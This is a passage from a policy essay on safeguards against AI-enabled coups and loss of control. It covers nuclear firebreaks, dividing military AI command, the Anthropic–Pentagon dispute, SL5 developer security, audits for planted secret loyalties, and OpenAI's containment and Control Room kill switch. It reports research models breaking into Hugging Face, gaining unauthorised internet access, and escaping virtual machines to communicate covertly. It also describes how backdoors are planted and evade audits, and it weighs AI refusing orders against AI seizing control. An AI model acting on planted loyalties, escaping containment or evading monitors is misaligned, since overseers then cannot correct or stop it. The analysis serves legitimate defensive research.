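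Good AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. If it had identified the false signal in 1983 as reflected sunlight, Petrov would have had no alarm to judge. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, unless the military used the time saved to demand a faster decision. These benefits are greatest when AI helps to rule out an attack. If it reports an attack, people need to confirm the report without relying on the same software.

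### Turning promises into safeguards

Several groups want to replace general promises with specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn human launch authority from a political principle into operational safeguards. The association has also proposed talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

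A firebreak could be simple. Engineers could connect a warning system to the command centre through a one-way link, so that the system could display an assessment but send nothing to the launch crews. The message system could block any order until a person had entered a code by hand. These measures would stop an AI system from issuing an order, but not from misleading the person who does. To guard against that, a rule could require officials to see the original sensor reports beside the AI's summary. Shanahan proposes that anyone preparing nuclear options should disclose where they used generative AI.

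The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Hays recommends independent audits, attack exercises, and putting reliability ahead of speed. Exercises could include false warnings to measure how often officials reject a confident but mistaken AI assessment.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposed rules between the two countries. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on AI attacking such systems on its own, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. The hotline could help if an AI agent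 broke into a command network without orders, since the targeted country might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

Each country would have trouble checking that the other was keeping such rules. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a command centre's software waits for a person to approve a launch, and no government is likely to let a rival inspect that software. A country can adopt one-way links, manual codes and exercises with false warnings without inspecting its rivals, and these measures protect it from its own AI systems whether or not its rivals do the same.

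## Dividing command over military and government AI

A president can order a nuclear launch alone, but crews still have to carry it out. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, so using them requires fewer people to cooperate. If AI systems also ran the supply depots, the police and the ministries, a leader might be able to use force at home with help from very few people.

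In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think AI could enable a coup even in an established democracy. One of their main proposals is to divide command over military AI so that nobody directs enough of it to stage one.

### Three ways to do without people

The argument starts from history. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. AI could remove that check through three risk factors:

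- Institutions could replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, most likely to an executive of the company that trained them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons far better than anyone else's.

These factors reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey only him could order them to train a secret loyalty into the next model, which could pass that loyalty on to its successors. Singular and secret loyalties matter most once governments and armed forces use AI widely. Exclusive access is dangerous even before then, because a small group could use it to plan a conventional coup or build weapons in secret.

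Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI and suggests a rule against each.

| Route | What the plotters need | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Weapons that put one leader's orders above everything else | No one person directs enough weapons for a coup |
| Secret loyalties | Weapons whose AI secretly serves the plotters | Several independent AI developers supply the AI |
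| Hacking | Much better hacking ability than the defenders | Use the strongest AI to secure military systems before fielding the weapons |
| Secret build-up | AI weapons research and automated factories | Government bodies oversee weapons research |

### Soldiers who did not obey

There is good historical evidence that soldiers can help stop a seizure of power by not carrying out orders. The generals' coup in Algiers in April 1961 collapsed within days, partly because many conscripts would not follow them. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many soldiers and police did little to carry out their orders, and members of parliament got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later cited this passivity, along with resistance from citizens, as a reason parliament could vote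 so quickly.

But coups have often succeeded despite this check. Forethought cites research that counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A coup leader therefore needs active help from a few people and inaction from the rest. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

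Rulers have needed fewer willing helpers than the argument first suggests. This weakens the premise, but it is also more worrying, because AI could make a difference before an army had automated most of its units. A few hundred machines that reliably follow orders might do the work of those battalions.

### How far AI could replace them

The forecast is less certain than the history. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. It estimates that by 2030 one AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system, assuming each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

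Evidence for the hacking part of the forecast has since grown stronger. In tests, AI models have taken over a mock factory and broken into a hardened corporate network, although neither test included human defenders.

There is less evidence that AI could replace soldiers and technicians. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. But people still build, launch and repair these drones, and pilot many of them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but adds that building robots that match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

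A government could test its vulnerability to a takeover by counting the people who must cooperate to keep its autonomous weapons working for a week. If 400 technicians have to refuel, rearm and repair 1,000 vehicles, they can stop a long campaign by walking out, but they offer much less protection against a coup that is over in a day.

The forecast also assumes that armed forces would buy AI that obeys one leader. Officials and the public would probably press for AI that follows the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. In a war, few people would want to delay a new weapon for further checks.

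### The proposed command rules

Forethought suggests two ways to keep any one person from directing too many weapons. Armed forces could keep the ordinary chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large group of weapons could act together, but only after several officials had approved the order. Bigger changes to the objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

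If several weapons manufacturers all use one developer's AI to design and run their machines, that developer could build secret loyalties into all of them. Forethought therefore recommends using several AI developers as well as several manufacturers, though the developers' models may still share mistakes.

Finally, when an order conflicts with the law, the AI should follow the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specifies which takes priority. The robots then sometimes carry out illegal orders that help a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. A law-following weapon would have to refuse some orders even when a commander insisted they were legal.

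As a backup, Forethought suggests a human-controlled remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. A faction with sole control of the switch could disable every weapon except its own and face no opposition, so each command needs a separate switch, or several keyholders need to approve the use of a shared one.

### A force of 1,000 vehicles

Suppose a country has 1,000 autonomous armed vehicles, and 300 of them could hold the capital if the rest stayed out of the fight. A general who commanded all 1,000 could carry out a plot without any other general. If five generals commanded 200 each, at least two would have to conspire, and any two would have enough with 400.

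Suppose each general independently has a 2% chance of joining a plot. With one general in charge, the risk is 2%. With five, the chance that at least two join is about 0.38%. If the loyal commands would fight back, the plotters would need three generals to outnumber them, and the chance of at least three joining is about 1 in 13,000.

Dividing the force increases the risk of a coup if 200 vehicles are enough to carry one out. Any of the five generals could then attempt it, and the chance that at least one would is 9.6%, almost five times the risk with a single general. The size of each command therefore matters more than the number of commands. Planners have to estimate the smallest force that could succeed, which is difficult, and keep every command well below it.

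The country could add protection inside each command by giving ten captains in each one control of 20 vehicles apiece. Each vehicle would accept orders only from its own captain, so a plot to move 300 vehicles would need 15 captains as well as two generals. This would restore some of the need for cooperation that coups have always faced.

Requiring joint approval, so that a single force moves only when three of its five generals agree, protects the country differently from splitting the force into five separate commands. The table compares the two arrangements.

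| Generals in the plot | Vehicles they control, separate commands | Vehicles they control, joint approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,000 |

Joint approval is better against two plotters, because they would control nothing. But three plotters would control the whole force, and the two loyal generals would have no vehicles to resist with.

Neither arrangement works if one cause can affect all five generals. A head of state who appoints them might choose five loyalists, or dismiss anyone who refuses an order. Fixed terms and confirmation by the legislature would make either move slower and more visible. The vehicles' AI is another shared cause. If all 1,000 vehicles run one model, they count as one party, however many generals command them. Three equal suppliers would each provide about 333 vehicles, which is still enough for a coup, so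 this country needs at least four.

### What the division costs

Joint approval slows every order. If the five generals take 1, 2, 4, 9 and 20 minutes to approve a request, requiring three approvals delays the order by 4 minutes, and requiring all five delays it by 20. Either delay is far too long for shooting down a missile, so the vehicles would need standing permission to defend themselves.

Separate commands may also fight an invader badly. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple formula for battles in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. In his formula, a force's fighting strength is the square of its numbers, and the winner's remaining strength is its initial strength minus the loser's.

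Suppose 500 equally good vehicles invade. Their strength is 500², or 250,000. The united force of 1,000 vehicles has a strength of 1,000², or 1,000,000, and would win with about 866 vehicles left. If the five commands of 200 vehicles each fought one after another, their combined strength would be only 5 × 200², or 200,000. They would lose all 1,000 vehicles, and about 224 invaders would survive.

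If only two of the commands fought together and the other three fought separately, the total would be 400² + 3 × 200², or 280,000, and the defenders would narrowly win. Lanchester's formula is crude, but it suggests that commands can stay separate in peacetime if they practise fighting together.

The country could let the commands merge during an invasion, but a coup leader might invent an emergency to unite them. To guard against this, the merger could end after a few days unless the legislature renewed it. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. They could operate abroad, but at home only against invaders and hostile AI systems, and human soldiers would deal with any uprising. This would make the merged force much less useful for a coup, provided the weapons could reliably tell citizens from invaders.

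### What American rules require

The United States already divides its forces among 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task. But it is putting the supply of autonomous weapons under fewer people. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Three months earlier, he had put the development and purchase of unmanned systems across the department under one office. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will set up its own part of the new command.

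The new command does not clearly break Forethought's first rule. Its announced purpose is to build autonomous systems and supply them to the rest of the military, and Hegseth wants to move buying decisions closer to front-line units. The main danger is a shared supplier or update channel. If the command gave every force the same software, whoever controlled that software could gain access to weapons in all 11 existing commands.

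The main American policy on such weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Exemptions from this review include supervised systems that target equipment, not people, to defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The directive also calls for protection against tampering and a way to deactivate weapons that behave in unintended ways.

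These approvals apply to a type of weapon, not to each order given to it. Once the officials have approved a vehicle, the directive doesn't limit how many of them one person may command. The officials also all work in the same department under the same president, so they are a weak check on a faction that includes the department's leaders.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed machines, though a coup could use both. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, the police or border forces either. This is a serious gap for preventing coups, because a leader who wanted to use force at home might turn to the police first.

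The policy's wording is also open to dispute. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the phrase about human judgement from its 2012 policy without clarifying it, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the department could change the policy on its own, because Congress has not made these limits law.

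### What AI developers tell their models

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that the rules developers set for their models were not designed with coups in mind. Anthropic has since addressed the subject directly. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. Anthropic reasons, much as Forethought does, that seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation and that AI might remove this check. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

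These documents offer limited protection against a military coup. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model may also fail to follow a written rule, or to recognise a coup in progress. Plotters could divide their work into requests that each look like ordinary lobbying, logistics or legal research. Forethought therefore recommends that developers also keep logs and review patterns of use over many sessions.

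### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a developer could hold a government to such limits. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said publicly that the department had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the limits. The company accepted that the department could choose other suppliers.

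The government did more than choose another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The court called the record supporting these actions "slim".

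Two courts reached different results under different laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August the California court found one designation invalid and ruled that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the one in the Washington case covers a risk from "any person".

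The appeals court's reasons matter for any AI that can refuse orders. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable and held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The court also relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to update it, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version once it was in use.

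On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

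Forethought expected contract terms to be a fairly durable safeguard, because a government cannot change them alone. This dispute is useful evidence about that claim, although nobody in it was attempting a coup. The department did not get Anthropic to change its terms, but it could cancel the contracts and turn to other companies. A limit in one company's contract therefore restricts a government only if its other suppliers insist on the same limit. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) describes an open letter in which OpenAI and Google employees urged their companies to do so.

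Two of the proposed safeguards conflict. Having several suppliers protects a country if one of them has a secret loyalty, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses an improper use. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would remove most of the conflict.

### A leader could remove the rules

A head of state powerful enough to threaten democracy may also be able to rewrite a directive or dismiss a general. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues for adopting them anyway. Some safeguards cannot be changed without another party's agreement, and the people who would lose influence have a reason to resist changes. Safeguards could also stop leaders who might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders who do not know who will hold power later have an interest in rules that would protect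 them too.

The last reason is weak for a leader who expects to stay in office, but the point about opportunity is more convincing. If all 1,000 vehicles already obey one person, that person can stage a coup with one order. But if the leader first has to replace generals, change the vehicles' software and cancel a supplier's contract, each step takes time and may alert the legislature, the courts or the public. The most durable safeguards are therefore those a leader cannot change by signing an order, such as approval keys held by people outside the executive.

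### The law may be unclear in a crisis

During a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim that the law is on their side. South Korea's president had a constitutional power to declare martial law in an emergency. On the night soldiers reached parliament, a law-following robot would have had to decide whether his orders were lawful, four months before the Constitutional Court ruled in April 2025 that he had used the power unlawfully.

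Forethought considers three ways an AI could interpret unclear rules and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows what the author of its rules intended, the author gains power through intentions that nobody else can see. If it follows a committee or court, that body could stage a coup by issuing absurd rulings, which human soldiers would probably ignore. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole that leads it to help a coup. Forethought recommends testing the rules and the AI on a vast number of unlikely and controversial cases before the AI is deployed.

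Testing will not cover every crisis, so the machines also need a default behavior. For weapons inside the country, the safest default is probably to stay where they are until the courts and the legislature agree. This favors whichever side already holds the capital, but it would prevent anyone from using autonomous vehicles to take the capital on a disputed order.

### A machine that refuses orders has power too

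An AI that can refuse orders could leave a country undefended, as the Defense Department feared. Soldiers can refuse too, but they decide separately. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, about 50 would refuse and the rest would carry on. If 1,000 vehicles run copies of one model and receive the same information, there may instead be a 5% chance that all of them refuse.

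The same problem limits how well AI models can prevent a coup by refusing illegal orders. When soldiers receive an illegal order, some may obey while others delay or warn someone. If a model mistakes the order for a lawful one, all its copies will obey. A single law-following model is therefore a poor substitute for the many people it replaces. Using several different models helps with both dangers.

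Letting AI refuse a narrow set of orders is also much safer than letting it intervene. If an AI-controlled vehicle stays in its depot because it judges an order illegal, it blocks only that action, and officers can switch it off or send soldiers instead. But if AI were allowed to use force on its own judgement, such as by attacking the general who gave the order, a mistaken or misaligned system could take over in the belief, or on the pretext, that it was stopping a coup. Forethought suggests that AI should alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, which would leave people to decide what to do.

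### Companies could gain a veto over elected governments

Voters do not choose the executives of AI companies. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to ASIS International. The same objection applies to Forethought's proposal for contracts that let both companies and governments veto especially dangerous uses. Forethought also considers AI executives the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, so giving them more influence over the armed forces is risky.

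A company's power to veto is less dangerous than the power to command, because a company cannot direct the army by refusing to supply a weapon. The veto gives a company more power when the government has no other supplier. If one company's AI runs all 1,000 of an army's vehicles, that company's refusal could disarm the country. If five companies' AIs run 200 vehicles each, one refusal affects a fifth of the force, and the government can replace that supplier.

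The objection is strongest when a company has to decide for itself what a government may do, as Anthropic did because Congress had not set the limits. If a legislature capped the number of autonomous weapons one person may command and barred their use against citizens, elected representatives would have made the decision, and a company that refused to break those limits would be obeying the law instead of overruling the government.

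## Protecting AI developers against their own insiders

Limits on military AI and the permissions and keys on a power grid both depend on a model behaving as its developer describes. An insider at the developer could change that behavior before any customer installs the model.

Suppose 40 electricity companies use the same AI agent as the example grid, and each lets it command 12 substations. An outside attacker would have to break into 40 separate networks to reach all 480 substations, but an insider at the developer who altered the agent's weights could reach them all with the next update. Dividing each grid into zones would not help if the same developer's agent worked in every zone.

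An insider could also copy the weights and run the model elsewhere without its safeguards, or secretly use a powerful model that the company has not released.

### An employee, a chief executive and an AI agent

Requiring a second person's approval is a strong defence against an ordinary employee, who usually controls only part of the work. A chief executive may never work with the model weights directly, but can give orders to the people who do, dismiss those who refuse and rewrite the company's rules. Forethought therefore wants security at AI developers to be "robust against senior executives". A chief executive who replaced the staff with obedient AI agents would not even have to worry about refusals.

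An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments is an insider too. When OpenAI replayed some sessions in which one of its models had misbehaved, new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It still missed some actions, such as when the model tried without good reason to reach other employees' computing jobs and failed. OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be low severity.

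### What the SL5 draft requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer could protect itself against the most capable states. Security Level 5, or SL5, a term from a 2024 RAND report, means security that could plausibly defeat an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The standard is a draft from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029 if they choose.

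In the draft, the weights of the most capable models sit in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connection. Computers in an enclave run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. AI agents run their experiments outside the enclaves, with few privileges.

Several of its measures bear directly on insiders:

- **Dual authorization.** The developer lists the privileged commands that need two people's approval, especially those involving protected models or their keys.
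- **Custodians.** At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present.
- **Split keys.** The developer can enforce dual authorization by dividing a cryptographic key, as in a threshold scheme, or with software that waits for several approvals. Split keys are harder to bypass, because an administrator could simply reconfigure the software.
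- **Control of information flows.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Incoming data waits in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags.

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, copying all of them would take about 231 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. At 10 megabytes a second it would take just over two days, so the developer has to set the limit low and keep most data-heavy work inside the enclave.

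This limit does not stop an insider from altering a model, which can take very little data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research in which about 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The main defence is to screen for such material, but Thiergart and colleagues say that detecting it reliably is still an open research problem.

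The draft also describes a misaligned AI system as a distinct kind of insider threat. It has no measures designed specifically for this threat, though many of its measures would help. The outgoing limit slows an agent as much as a person. Dual authorization helps only if agents hold none of the approvals and the human approvers check requests carefully. Most testers in Anthropic's coding experiment did not check carefully.

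### Rules that a chief executive could change

Dual authorization binds a chief executive as much as anyone else, provided split keys or hardware enforce it. A chief executive who is not a custodian cannot enter a protected room unescorted or approve an operation on model weights without a custodian.

But the draft leaves the developer to decide which models need this protection and which commands need two approvals. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facilities. A chief executive could change these decisions without defeating any security measures. The last column of the table is based on an idea from the internet's root key, which outsiders help to guard.

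| Measure | How a chief executive could remove it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals for work on weights | Take the command off the list | An outsider must approve changes to the list |
| Custodians and split keys | Appoint people who will obey | At least one essential keyholder works elsewhere |
| Enclaves for the most capable models | Classify a model as less capable | An outside evaluator classifies the models |
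| Certified facilities | Replace the officer who certifies them | An outside body certifies them |
| Limit on outgoing data | Order engineers to replace the hardware | Tampering sets off an alarm outside the company |

Suppose a chief executive is an authorised approver and needs one custodian's help to make an improper change. If the company has ten custodians, and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 65%. With three custodians it is 27%, but the company is more likely to find none available when it needs one. If there are ten custodians but the change also needs approval from an outsider, who has the same 10% chance of agreeing, the risk falls to 6.5%. The executive also takes a risk by asking, because anyone who refuses can warn the board.

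Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough for SL5 without government help. Such help might catch a foreign spy, but it could also give officials more influence over who guards the weights. Officials are a possible source of secret loyalties, so they should not choose all the custodians either.

Forethought also recommends that AI systems used for development refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. This would restore some of the resistance that human engineers provide. A chief executive who could retrain those systems could remove these refusals, so changes to the systems need the same approvals as changes to the products they build.

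### How far developers have got

There is little public evidence of how close any developer is to SL5. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that does not mean their companies meet it or endorse all of it. The hardware suggests that nobody had fully reached SL5 when the draft appeared in March 2026. SL5 requires AI chips that can protect a model even from the computer they are installed in, and that resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and that commercial designs did not cover physical attacks.

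OpenAI has taken some steps in the same direction, mainly to contain its own models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reduced standing privileges (permissions that users and programs hold all the time) and removed shared services that might have been vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August many computing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to safer systems. OpenAI said the work had come at great cost and delayed its research.

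Containment failed again on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents use instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three barriers around a model in training: a sandbox that restricts its privileges, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the computing cluster off from the internet.

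Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of its virtual machines. Engadget reports that the models escaped from some of these machines and found an unauthorised way to communicate. OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added monitoring for models that try to collaborate. This testing is valuable, but the attacking models might not report a way out if they shared a secret loyalty with the model in training.

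OpenAI's ban is also narrower than the SL5 design, which keeps a model behind the air gap both during training and when staff use it. According to IT之家, once a model moves to internal use at OpenAI, employees can give it access to the wider internet and the company's code and internal messages. Neither kind of isolation stops an authorised insider from altering the model where it is.

### Looking for secret loyalties

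If an insider alters a model, auditors may still find the change by examining the training data, the training code or the model itself.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditors can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using the model's training data, its behaviour and its internal activity. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

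The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors full access. But the auditors had reason to expect a problem, and the hidden objective was not loyalty to a person.

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested a planted loyalty by training three sizes of an open model, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with certain users. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. They almost never did it for a different politician or in the wrong circumstances, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

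Auditors who could only converse with the models, or prompt them in similar ways, did very badly.

| What the auditors knew | Share of attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that triggered this loyalty | 0% |
| Who benefited from it | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and test |

Even a low detection rate can be useful once the auditors have a name. If each question has a 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, and the attempts are independent, ten questions have about an 84% chance of revealing it at least once. But when harmful examples made up a smaller share of the training data, the detection rate was at most about 3%.

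Auditors at an AI company could start with a short list of likely beneficiaries, such as its executives and senior officials. Checking 10 people in 40 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 8,000 conversations. Checking 500 people would take 400,000. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately long list.

Examining the training data worked better. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated random samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. When only about 3% was harmful, three got the highest rating, and one of those was harmful, which is enough to start an investigation.

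Small samples will miss rarer material, however. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of containing any. Developers therefore need to screen all their training data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such screening. But they needed about 60,000 training conversations to plant loyalty to a politician, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a simple fixed response to one phrase. A loyalty that requires the model to recognise many situations may leave more evidence.

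Examining a model's internals may reveal hidden behaviours that conversation with it does not. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple measurements of internal activity detected some hidden behaviours, though they did not test this themselves. Nobody yet knows how well such measurements work on a model trained to defeat them. Other research they cite found that hidden behaviours can survive safety training, so a developer that finds one should probably return to an earlier, clean version of the model.

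A chief executive could also defeat an audit by showing the auditors data or code other than what the company used. The signed records that SL5 requires from AI chips could help, because they can prove which authorised software a chip was running. Auditors would need a similar record for the data, such as a digital fingerprint that someone outside the company stores before training begins.

Outside auditors have started to get some of this access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, depending on their task. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That description fits a loyalty planted by a rogue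 employee better than one planted on the chief executive's orders.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

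### A stop within 35 seconds

Apollo's assessment will take four months, but a model that is breaking out of its test environment needs stopping in minutes. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's program gets an identification number from Control Room. If a model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe enough.
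2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model asks Control Room whether that number is still valid.
3. To stop the job, someone tells Control Room to cancel the number.
4. The software then refuses the job's requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from storing recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

This design suits an AI agent that writes its own code well, because the check is in the software that runs the model, not in the job's program. After a job is stopped, its program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests. In November this safeguard covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая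 за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A stop could therefore take about an hour, far longer than a model took to reach the control zone of Booz Allen's mock factory. OpenAI's monitoring system, itself an AI model, can now order a stop directly, so the fastest stops may take much less time.

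Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. The company has separate controls for models that customers use, and neither set of controls can stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room.

### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it

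Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, so no single office holds that power. Raj's account does not cover who can restart a stopped job, exempt one from the checks or switch Control Room off, and these powers would be more useful to someone seeking sole control. A chief executive who could stop everyone else's jobs while exempting their own would be the only person able to use the company's most capable models. An AI monitor secretly loyal to that executive could help by stopping rival jobs and ignoring the exempt one.

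The rule that suits software updates would also work here: one person can stop a job, but several must agree to restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes only time and money. At least one of the people who approve a restart should be someone the chief executive cannot give orders to, such as a board member or an outside evaluator. The same group should be able to overrule a stop, or any one person could block the company's work indefinitely.

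OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could fill part of this role. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that its four members can halt the release of a model they consider unsafe. Altman left the committee in 2024. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight as chair a key part of their agreements with OpenAI, which makes that oversight harder for a chief executive to remove. But all four members were also on OpenAI's board, and Kolter would not say whether they had ever halted a release.

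A faction using an unreleased model inside the company would not need permission to release it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and says the committee may oversee those decisions. To guard against a faction that includes the chief executive, that oversight would have to be compulsory, and the committee would need its own way to see which models are running and stop them.

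## Sharing access to the most capable AI

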